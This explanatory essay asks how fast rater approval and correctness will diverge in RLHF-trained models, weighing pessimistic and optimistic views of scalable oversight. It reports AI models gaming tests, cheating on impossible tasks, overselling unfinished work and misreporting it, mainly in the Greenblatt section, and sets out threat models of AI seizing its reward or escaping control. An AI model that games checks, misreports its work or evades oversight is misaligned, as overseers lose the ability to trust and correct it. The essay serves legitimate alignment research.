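# How fast rater approval and correctness will diverge as AI models surpass their raters

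## What approval and correctness mean, and how training can separate them

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. A program that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers also train the model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of their judgements, score highly. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

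Raters sometimes approve answers that are wrong. Approval is the share of a model's outputs that raters judge correct. Correctness is the share that are correct by a standard independent of the rater. The approval-correctness gap is approval minus correctness, measured on the same outputs. Researchers disagree about how fast this gap will grow once models know more than the people rating them. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because the same gap can arise in very different situations.

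### The training pipeline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a text-predicting model on good examples of instructions and responses. Second, the fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, and raters rank or compare them. Developers use these judgments to train a separate reward model to predict which response a rater would prefer. Third, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

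The reward model predicts raters' preferences by giving each response y a score r(y). Under the widely used Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The scores therefore summarize what raters preferred, whatever their reasons.

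Some variants of this procedure, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the explicit reward model and train directly on the comparisons, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. AI judges can replace human raters, which is cheaper but may pass on the judges' biases. Commercial developers usually run the procedure more than once. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes repeated rounds of post-training for ChatGPT, each with fine-tuning on ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals "from a variety of sources".

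The method works well enough to have become standard. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger models without the training. But the training rewards correctness only as far as raters recognize it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts this with training on verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a program's unit tests or a proof checker. A learned reward that favours wrong answers may still be an accurate record of what raters liked, whereas a verifier that favours them has been badly specified.

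### Correctness, human rating and training reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines three rewards. The oracle reward, R*, is what developers want the model to achieve, such as a correct answer or a working program. Experts with no time limit, often several together, usually establish it, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is the judgement developers collect in practice, typically from individuals in a hurry, who miss subtle errors and tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, such as a reward model.

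In their programming task, Wen and colleagues gave a program the oracle reward if it passed every unit test in the benchmark, about 34 per problem on average. They based the human reward on experienced Python programmers, who had ten minutes to judge a program and in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. The training reward was therefore 1 for any program that passed the two simplest tests. This stand-in correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between human raters. True correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49, so a reward that closely imitated the raters also reproduced their mistakes.

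Training can go wrong in two places along this chain. A model may find outputs that score well with the reward model but look bad to people. This wastes training, but raters reject the outputs, so approval falls along with correctness. A model may also find outputs that score well with the reward model and look right to people but are wrong. This case is more troublesome because only it widens the gap between approval and correctness. Both are reward hacking, which *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), following a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues, describes as scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on the objective behind it. Fabricated citations are an example, since a rater can tell them from real ones only by looking up the sources, which is the part of the job that takes the most effort.

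Training can separate approval from correctness without anyone intending it. If a model's answer is wrong in a way that raters notice, training can raise its score by making it right or by making the mistake harder to notice. The reward is the same either way, so the outcome depends on which is easier for that model on that task. Wen and colleagues reported approval rising more than correctness in their experiment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute the experimental set-up but accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that feedback from paid annotators differs in important ways from feedback from users. OpenAI had trouble with user feedback in 2025. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down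 clicks as a further reward signal for ChatGPT, and later acknowledged that its changes had weakened the main signal, which had been restraining sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy).

### The arithmetic of the gap

Take a batch of outputs of which a share c is correct. Raters approve a share h of the correct outputs, the hit rate, and a share m of the wrong ones, the miss rate, which papers often call the human false positive rate. Everything approved is either a correct output that raters accepted or a wrong one that they let through, so

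approval = c·h + (1 − c)·m

and, after subtracting c,

gap = (1 − c)·m − c·(1 − h).

The gap is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are correct but rejected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity for AI judges and builds on a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect evaluators such as diagnostic tests. An identity of the same form holds for paired comparisons, with c replaced by the rate at which one answer deserves to win.

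Approval can be higher or lower than correctness. It is higher only while c, the fraction of outputs that are correct, is below m/(m + 1 − h), where m is the fraction of wrong outputs that raters accept and h is the fraction of correct outputs they accept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge who accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge's approval rate overstates correctness until c reaches 0.75 and understates it after that. If rater error rates stay constant, approval minus correctness shrinks as models improve and eventually turns negative, so a shrinking gap is not evidence that raters have improved.

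An invented example shows how much information a single figure can leave out. Raters judge 1,000 outputs from each of two models. Model A has c = 0.60, h = 0.90 and m = 0.40. Its successor, model B, has c = 0.80, h = 0.95 and m = 0.70.

| Invented example, per 1,000 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 600 | 800 |
| Correct and approved | 540 | 760 |
| Wrong outputs | 400 | 200 |
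| Wrong but approved | 160 | 140 |
| Approval | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answers among those approved | 23% | 16% |

The gap is the same for both models, but the table supports both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. Approved answers are now wrong about 16% of the time instead of 23%, so people who rely on them are harmed less often. However, raters now catch 30% of errors, down from 60%, which raises doubt about whether supervision still works. If they had judged model B with the same error rates they showed on model A, its gap would have been zero.

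The pessimist's figure also matters for training, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises expected approval by h − m. This reward for being right is 0.50 for model A and 0.25 for model B. If m reached h, approval would carry no information about correctness, and training on it would give the model no general push towards right answers.

But a rising miss rate does not by itself show that errors have become more convincing. In the example, raters caught 240 of model A's errors and missed 160. If the developer fixed 180 of the caught errors and 20 of the missed ones, raters would miss 140 of the remaining 200. The miss rate would rise from 40% to 70% because most of the fixed errors were ones that raters caught, even though the remaining errors were unchanged. For this reason, Wen and colleagues compute the miss rate only on questions that the model gets wrong both before and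 after training. This holds the questions constant, though the errors may still differ.

An evaluator also cannot measure h and m once and reuse them for the next model. Solving the first equation for correctness gives c = (approval − m)/(h − m). Anyone who put model B's approval of 0.90 into this formula with the rates measured on model A would get (0.90 − 0.40)/0.50 = 1.00 and conclude that model B never errs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that h − m varied between models when AI judges graded answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions in many subjects. On biology questions, one judge's h − m was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and a second judge's was 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics the differences were small enough to be chance. In biology, a correction that used the same rates for both models could rank the less accurate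 model higher with high confidence. Human raters may be steadier than these AI judges, but the result is reason enough to treat the miss rate as depending on the model as well as the rater.

### Three ways a gap can grow

The question "does the gap grow as AI improves?" combines at least three questions, and their answers may differ.

Optimization pressure is how far training has pushed a model towards higher reward. In Shapira and colleagues' idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response y by a weight, exp(β·r(y)), and then rescales the probabilities, where r(y) is the reward and β is the pressure. A trait such as agreeing with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with this weight among the original model's responses. When the pressure is weak, the trait's frequency changes by roughly β times the covariance between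 the trait and the reward. Picking the highest-scoring of N sampled answers has a similar effect, with N as the pressure.

The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the original model shows the trait, so training has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. The direction of the shift can reverse as pressure rises, because a few wrong answers with extremely high scores have little effect at small β but can dominate at large β. More training could therefore still cause harm even if mild training looks harmless.

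Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to supply the "gold" score, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. With further optimization, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This divergence did not require a larger language model.

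Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same reward model and expected the larger one to exploit it faster. Instead, the gold scores of both peaked after almost the same amount of optimization, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same. The larger model started out better and gained less from the optimization. This is evidence against the assumption that bigger models automatically exploit reward models more, but it is limited. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment could not test whether larger models make errors that people find harder to see.

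Harder tasks can also widen the gap, even if the model and its training stay the same. Suppose the invented model A gets a harder batch on which only 40% of its outputs are correct, while the raters are as good as before. The gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 because there are more wrong outputs to approve and fewer correct ones to reject. If the raters also find errors harder to spot on these tasks, m rises and the gap widens further.

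All of these changes often happen together in a new generation of models, which is larger, trained with more reinforcement learning and given harder problems by its users. A curve fitted to successive releases would combine the effects of these changes, and projecting it forward assumes that the mix of changes stays the same.

### What it means to surpass the rater

The capability gap is how far a model's ability on a task exceeds the rater's. It is defined per task because a model can surpass a particular rater on one kind of question long before it surpasses people in general at everything, and the miss rate can start to climb on that kind of question. Research on scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision reliable when the model is more capable than its supervisor, covers a broader situation. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and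 colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

Even on a single task, whether a model surpasses its raters depends on who is rating and for how long. Bowman and colleagues had people answer 100 questions on each of two tasks, with five people per task, and compared them with an AI assistant. On specialized exam questions, one person working without help scored 84%, against 57% for the other four, and beat the assistant's best result. On questions about short stories, the figures were 89% and 49%, and the top scorer again beat the assistant. The researchers excluded both top scorers from the analysis because the experiment needed participants who knew less than the model. The stories ran to about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. College-educated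 English speakers can normally answer such questions, so the assistant was ahead largely because of the time limit.

A model can also surpass a rater at answering questions without surpassing that rater at judging answers. Someone who could not have written a proof may still find the faulty step in it. The miss rate depends on how well the rater judges answers, so experiments are needed to show how closely it follows the capability gap, which describes the ability to answer questions.

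Researchers can still measure all of these quantities when a model surpasses hurried raters but not careful experts, because the experts can tell which outputs were right. If the model surpasses the experts too, and the task has no test or proof checker, c becomes uncertain, which makes h, m and the gap uncertain as well.

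## The case that the gap will widen quickly

People who expect approval and correctness to diverge quickly agree that training rewards whatever raters approve, including some wrong answers. They disagree about how the gap will grow. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, described a gradual drift. The AI risk writers Ajeya Cotra and John Wentworth argued that more capable models learn to exploit raters' mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, described methods that work on weak systems and then fail abruptly on strong ones. A gradual drift should already be visible in current models, but a model that will fail abruptly could look well behaved until it does.

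### Gradual drift

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects machine learning to widen the advantage that goals people can measure quickly already have over goals they cannot. His reason is that machine learning can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever someone can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but no quick measurement shows whether they have helped Bob decide if Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano gives several such pairs, including reducing reported crime and reducing actual crime. The pair closest to approval and correctness is persuading someone and helping that person work out what is true.

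People would notice some of the resulting failures, improve their measures and forbid the worst abuses. Christiano expects this to work "for a while", until the system becomes too complicated for people to repair unaided. They would then leave the repairs to more automated trial and error, which again optimizes for something measurable. There may never be a time when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

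Christiano's forecast implies that the gap will stay nearly constant while fixes keep pace with new flaws, and then widen slowly. It is the least dramatic forecast described here, and he calls the outcome "slow-rolling". Optimization favours whatever scores well almost by definition, but the forecast also rests on the empirical premise that people will find and fix flaws in their measures more slowly than training finds new ones. We could reject that premise for particular kinds of task if several generations of models were scored on them by a standard independent of the raters, and the miss rate kept falling after each round of fixes. OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in 2025 is weak evidence either way. A new reward signal did make the model worse, but the company found the problem, and flattery is easier to see than a confident error about an obscure drug interaction. Christiano's examples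 also differ from a rater reading an answer, since they concern companies, police forces and legislatures.

### Better prediction of raters' mistakes

Yudkowsky argues that human errors are regular and predictable. Random errors would do little damage, because training averages over many judgements. An image classifier can learn to recognize handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the right label is still the most common one for each digit. But if most raters share a false belief, the wrong answer is the most common label, and more data only raises the probability the model assigns to it. In the notation of the previous section, the miss rate m exceeds the hit rate h on those questions, so a model raises its approval by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

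Wentworth gives examples of how this could happen, though he writes as a fictional pessimist and warns that he would not endorse every line. A model that learned the truth about a subject from expert papers may later learn to repeat a popular misconception because raters reward it. It may also recommend options with good immediate results and terrible delayed ones, as leaded petrol had, because raters score the answer before the delayed results appear.

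Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), considers a powerful model trained with human feedback on many difficult tasks at once, including software development and novel writing. In her scenario, the model learns to optimize the measured quality of its work instead of the actual quality. She argues that this could eventually escalate to the model taking control of its own reward by force and defending that control against people. Such a takeover goes well beyond a gap between ratings and correctness, but both start with the model optimizing measured quality.

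An invented model shows what the speed would depend on. Suppose raters share a false belief on a fraction e of questions and judge the rest perfectly. The language model knows the true answer to a share T of all questions, and has learned to repeat a share E of the raters' false beliefs. Where it has learned the false belief it gives that answer, and elsewhere it gives the true answer if it knows it. If its knowledge is spread evenly over the questions,

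correctness = T(1 − e·E)

approval = T(1 − e) + e·E

If raters hold a false belief on 10% of questions (e = 0.10) and a model knows the true answer to 90% (T = 0.90), a model that has learned none of the raters' errors is correct on 90% of questions but is approved on only 81%, because raters reject its true answers where they hold the false belief. A model that has learned all of their errors is correct on 81% and approved on 91%. If models master the task first and the raters' errors later, correctness rises and then falls as models become more capable, while approval rises throughout. How fast approval and correctness diverge therefore depends on how quickly E, the share of the raters' errors that the model has learned, grows relative to T.

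The same equations limit this argument, because the gap can never exceed e and so stops growing once a model has learned every shared mistake. The gap can keep accelerating only if e also rises. That would happen if people gave more capable models questions that raters were worse at judging, as pessimists usually assume people will.

Wentworth argued that models can exploit raters despite the training penalty for moving far from the starting model. The starting model learned from the internet, which is full of bluffing and persuasion, so a model can mislead people without moving far from it. He also doesn't find it reassuring that current models don't threaten or bribe their raters, because a paid rater has no reason to believe a chatbot's threat and tricking the rater works better.

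He also argued that ordinary trial and error is poor at catching this kind of failure, because developers fix the errors they notice, and they rely on raters who have already missed these. He made this point about early experiments on text summaries, in which people's preference for a model's summaries rose and then fell as training continued. People were the final judges in those experiments, so the results could not reveal summaries that everyone wrongly liked.

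This last argument could make the position unfalsifiable, since a lack of visible failures would not count against it. Wentworth avoided that by asking for experiments that judge models by a better standard than the labels used to train them. Such experiments could test the premise that more capable models learn raters' errors faster than they learn the task. Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same raters' judgements of the same questions and count how often each model repeats a belief that the raters hold and experts know to be false. If the largest model did so no more often than the smallest, the argument would lose its main support. There was little evidence when Wentworth wrote. He relied partly on people who had worked with RLHF, who told him that larger models exploit raters more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no such effect of size when they used a reward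 model in place of the raters.

### A sudden break above human level

More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky discussed an AI whose overseers press a reward button when it behaves morally. This works while they can outwit the AI. Near human level, the AI gains a reason to claim that the training has worked, whether or not it has. Far above human level, it can take control of the button and no longer needs the overseers' approval. On this account, the gap between approval and correctness might stay small for years and then jump, and a curve fitted to those early years would not predict the jump.

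The second half of *What failure looks like* describes how this could arise without anyone designing it. Training searches over a vast number of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake also scores well, because doing what the developers want is a good way to gain influence. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker. Such systems would stay useful until people could no longer recover from many of them failing together. At that point, Christiano writes, there could be a "rapid phase transition" to a complete loss of control.

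Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce such policies. He sees a reason for hope in that training makes small changes to policies that already succeed, so a model may be roughly doing the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But a later change that slightly increased its influence-seeking could improve its score as much as one that slightly improved its understanding of the goal.

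Two of the argument's premises are empirical: that training produces models with aims beyond approval, and that these models behave well only while they have to. A small, steady gap cannot refute either premise, because the argument predicts such a gap until it suddenly widens. Direct evidence would have to come from inside the models or from situations where a model believes it can act without consequences. Experiments with deliberately weak supervisors can at least show whether behaviour changes abruptly as a model becomes more capable than its supervisor, and some have found sudden shifts. But such a shift may happen because a model finds a new flaw in its reward, which requires no long-term plan.

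### Greenblatt's account of current models

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the most direct recent claim about speed in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He writes that AI models seem to be improving faster at making their outputs "seem good and useful" than at making them actually good and useful, especially where the work is hard to check. He says working with them often feels productive until he later finds that they achieved much less than it seemed.

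He bases this mainly on his own use of Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and on other people's impressions. His use is unusual because he often has groups of AI agents work for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see these problems much less often.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and convert it to asynchronous code, which lets operations overlap. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described the old code as kept for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no. In another case, a model merged several competing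 solutions to an optimization task without clearly warning him that one had got its high score by cheating. The model knew about the cheating and said so as soon as he asked.

Greenblatt also set AI reviewers to check the work, which makes them raters in the sense used here. They helped, but the working agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them that an unfinished task was complete, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. The reviewers' scores could track actual progress surprisingly poorly, partly because runs with cheating achieved less but looked better. He estimates that prompts and checks tailored to specific problems resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of a related one. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

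He suspects the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If graders penalize a visible failure more than an omission, a model can learn to skip the difficult part and say little about it. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and does not think it is deliberate sabotage. He acknowledges that some of the incidents may simply be due to a lack of ability.

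These observations are good evidence that a gap exists on his kind of task, since he repeatedly discovered that work he had thought complete was not. They are much weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth would require comparable measurements at two dates, and he reports no rates of approval or correctness. His comparison of the two models gives mixed results. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which he attributes mostly to its ability to handle 1 million tokens (word fragments) of text at once instead of 200,000. It cheated much more, but he had begun giving it tasks that invite cheating at about the time it was released. He also notes that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to. Earlier models cheated at a similar rate, so the problem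 persisted on this measure but did not grow.

The forecasts in the post are more optimistic than its title suggests. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the top few obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are about tasks that are as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6, and as hard to verify, so success on the tasks that defeated earlier models would not be enough. He is more confident that models will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling their work.

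He thinks it very likely, however, that similar behaviour will persist on tasks that are very difficult to check. Experts often disagree about these tasks, no program can verify the results, and judging the work may be little easier than doing it. Commercial pressure pushes developers to remove failures that customers notice, but he is somewhat sceptical that it will lead them to remove the others. He expects a future he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable models produce poor work that looks good in the areas where people are least able to tell the difference. The gap could then shrink wherever anyone measures it and stay open elsewhere. A correct 70% forecast would therefore not settle the wider question, and a fall in observed overselling would do so only if someone also checked the work by an independent standard.

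### Reflex or pursuit of approval

Other frequent users of these models recognize the behaviour Greenblatt describes but interpret it as a set of reflexes. They reason that a model pursuing a user's approval should change tactics when it learns what that user dislikes. In practice, they say, a user can explain that overselling is unwelcome, and the model will agree, explain why, and oversell again. That looks like a habit that was rewarded in training and persists even when it no longer wins approval.

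Proponents of this reply accept evidence that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but suggest that this happens mainly in situations that resemble a graded test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score because the model cheated so often on the tasks. Yet some programmers who use the same model daily say they have never seen it cheat. Supervision may also explain part of the difference, since evaluation tasks run for longer without a person stepping in.

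Greenblatt is closer to this view than the dispute suggests. He too attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of learned heuristics and doubts that a single coherent aim lies behind it. The two sides still disagree about how the behaviour will change as models improve. People can learn to recognize a fixed habit, so they should miss it less often with experience, whereas a model that pursued approval could find each new rater's weak points. The reply is therefore a serious objection to forecasts of acceleration or sudden collapse. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of gradual drift, because each new round of training can select new habits that get past the current graders, even if no model adapts to anyone during a conversation.

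Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by giving a model the same task with different, believable information about what its judge rewards, in settings that look like ordinary use. If the model's errors and the way it presented them changed to suit the judge, the reflex account would be wrong for that setting.

### Research that people judge badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the pessimistic argument to a task where a hidden gap could do great damage. It examines a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers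 deploy the new generation, which then helps assess its successor.

The paper assumes that none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. The problem it describes comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a picture is fuzzy because people can't state the rule they use, but it is easy to supervise because they get it right. Judging what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. People can't safely check the answer by deploying the more capable model and seeing whether it causes a disaster.

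Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect people to miss more errors in such work when AI agents produce it. Training on human feedback shifts the remaining errors toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague would not, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some solutions may rely on concepts that no human reviewer can follow. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully.

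Results that are individually sound can still lead to a false conclusion when combined. The paper describes a hypothetical set of ten studies that each suggest the next model is safe but share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand, and that each study gives a reassuring result with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and all ten results are reassuring, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, each study gives a reassuring result with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is scheming. The same ten results then leave the chance of scheming at about 9%. A reviewer who checked each study and found no fault could therefore still understate the risk by a factor of about ninety.

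Scientists have usually corrected bad judgements by repeated testing, as physicists did with the belief that an ether carries light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because developers might discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. They see two alternatives. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or they could break hard judgements into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues find unsolved problems in both, since nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can score, and existing ways of recombining small judgements do not properly account for shared assumptions.

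The paper cites reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. It does not measure the gap, and it accepts that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily. Its central empirical premise is that more errors will escape review in AI-generated research than in equivalent human work. Testing this requires comparing the number of undetected errors per study in AI and human research on the same question. A higher miss rate would not be enough, because reviewers can miss a larger share of errors while fewer escape in total.

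Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could provide such evidence. Agents could work on research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended. Non-experts could review work that experts can score. In a third design, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If reviewers in these trials missed no more errors per study from agents than from human researchers, and this held as the agents became more capable, the paper's forecast would lose support for every task whose answer eventually becomes known.

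## The case that the gap will stay manageable

Researchers who expect the gap to stay manageable mostly accept that raters make mistakes and that training rewards whatever raters approve. They still expect approval to stay close to correctness, for two reasons. People can judge work they could not have produced, and AI assistants can help them do it. Models also learn a lot about the world and what people want before any rater sees their answers.

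Few of these researchers claim that human judgement will always keep up with AI models. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI and now works on it at Anthropic, expects that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators". He wants human judgement to remain reliable long enough to supervise AI systems that are better than people at alignment research. Those systems could then help with the harder problem of aligning their successors.

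### Judging work and producing it

Leike's central claim is that "evaluation is easier than generation". If he is right, raters may still be able to tell a model's good answers from its bad ones after it surpasses them at answering questions. The clearest cases are formal. Finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions can take impractically long, but anyone can check proposed values by going down the list. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has this property, though nobody has proved it. Leike sees the same pattern in ordinary life, where football spectators can follow who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare phones they could not design.

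Leike's example closest to research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. In an experiment where two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Leike considers this remarkably high for so little effort. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, which makes the result less impressive. Committees can also agree because they share a blind spot, and Leike leaves open whether accepted papers advance knowledge.

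He also lists exceptions. Buyers cannot test nutritional supplements without a laboratory, and the market is often full of products that lack the ingredients on the label. Deliberate deception is even harder to catch. Someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a hidden flaw in the resulting model, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will miss it. If reviewers cannot safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

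Critics argue that training on approval pushes models towards such exceptions. Reviewers have experience with proposals from people trying to solve a problem, which is weak evidence of how they would handle proposals that a very capable model had optimized for a high score. Reviewers may also lack the right criteria. In 2007, a banker who rated investment strategies by their recent returns and apparent safety would have favoured mortgage-backed securities. Applying those criteria more carefully would not have helped, and noticing what the criteria left out took a better understanding of the market than finding investments that scored well on them.

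Both objections are strongest for conceptual research, where no quick experiment can show who is right. Leike answers that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would already be in trouble, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. That is fair, but it shows only that the difficulty is not unique to AI. People can also weigh a colleague's record and motives, which is harder to do with an unfamiliar model.

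The answer probably differs within the field. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* starts from the observation that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others. Leike is less confident about the difficult parts in his later *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He writes that his team has made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of 2025. He does not know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks his team has labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques add little.

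If checking answers is easier than producing them, the gap should open late. The miss rate would stay roughly level as models became better than raters at answering, and rise only when the models' work became too difficult for the raters to judge. An early rise would count against Leike's claim, especially on a task where checking looked easy. The length of the delay would vary from task to task, and even if the claim is right, the gap could grow quickly once it opened.

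### Assistance that improves with the models

AI assistance could prolong that delay by improving the raters' judgement as models improve. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes scalable oversight as training AIs "to help us supervise". In 2022 he favoured a version called recursive reward modelling, in which people first train a model on a task they can judge alone, such as finding flaws in a short program. They use that model's help to judge a harder task, and their judgements train a model for the harder task. That model can then help them judge something harder still. Leike expects people with an assistant to have an advantage over an equally capable model that is producing answers, because they and the assistant only have to evaluate the answers.

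Assistance for raters could briefly delay the gap between approval and correctness or prevent it entirely, depending on how fast it improves their judgement compared with how fast models improve. Suppose that on an invented scale of difficulty, raters can judge work 10 points beyond what models now produce, and each generation of models gains 4 points. If raters' judgement never improves, they lose their lead after two and a half generations. If assistance adds 2 points per generation to what they can judge, the lead lasts five generations, and if it adds 4 points, they never lose it.

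Leike was encouraged by an early experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws, although he notes that the task was not hard for people. Models may also leave out flaws they could have reported, so his team compared how well models could detect flaws with how well they pointed them out. The difference was surprisingly small, but Leike was worried that it did not shrink in larger models.

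Some knowledge may be impossible to pass on. Leike imagines a model that accurately predicts the effects of drugs but cannot explain its predictions. Even with an equally capable assistant, people would need a trial to tell whether one of the model's drugs was safe, and a trial would miss side effects that appeared very slowly.

Leike's general answer is to reject work that nobody can verify. If a program relies on the model's hunch that some number is prime, the assistant can point out that there is no evidence, and people can discard the program even though the hunch may be right. Raters would then approve a smaller share of both incorrect and correct work, so approval could fall below correctness. He thinks developers could accept losing some useful work in automated alignment research because such a system does not compete directly with less careful products. They would find that loss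 harder to accept in a commercial assistant.

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that each controllable generation of AI can help control the next, and that "this process can continue indefinitely". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Mikhail Samin objects in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that success with systems below human ability is little evidence about controlling systems above it. Someone still has to show that a less capable system can supervise a more capable one.

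Researchers could test whether assistance keeps up by improving the assistant and the supervised model together and measuring the share of errors that assisted raters miss on the same kind of task. If that share grew, assistance would be falling behind, even if each new assistant was better than the last at finding errors in older models' work.

### Imperfect labels and existing knowledge

To predict text well, a model has to learn many facts during pretraining, before it gets any human feedback. Raters may then only have to show it that people want the true answer. A history teacher who misgrades one answer in five would still show a well-read student which kind of answer earns marks. This is the reasoning behind weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*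 (2026) uses the same setup as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

As Yudkowsky's argument implies, this works best when the raters' mistakes are irregular. Suppose a rater labels statements as true or false and is right 80% of the time, but half of the errors follow a pattern. A model that learns this pattern as well as the truth matches 90% of the labels, so it earns a higher reward than one that learns only the truth. The optimistic case then depends on the truth being easier to learn than the pattern, and on training stopping before the model learns both.

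Where that holds, the gap would be close to zero or negative, as it was for the invented model that had learned none of its raters' false beliefs. It would not grow as models became more knowledgeable. The test of the pessimists' claim about shared errors would also test this argument. If larger models repeated more of those errors, the extra knowledge from pretraining would not be preventing them.

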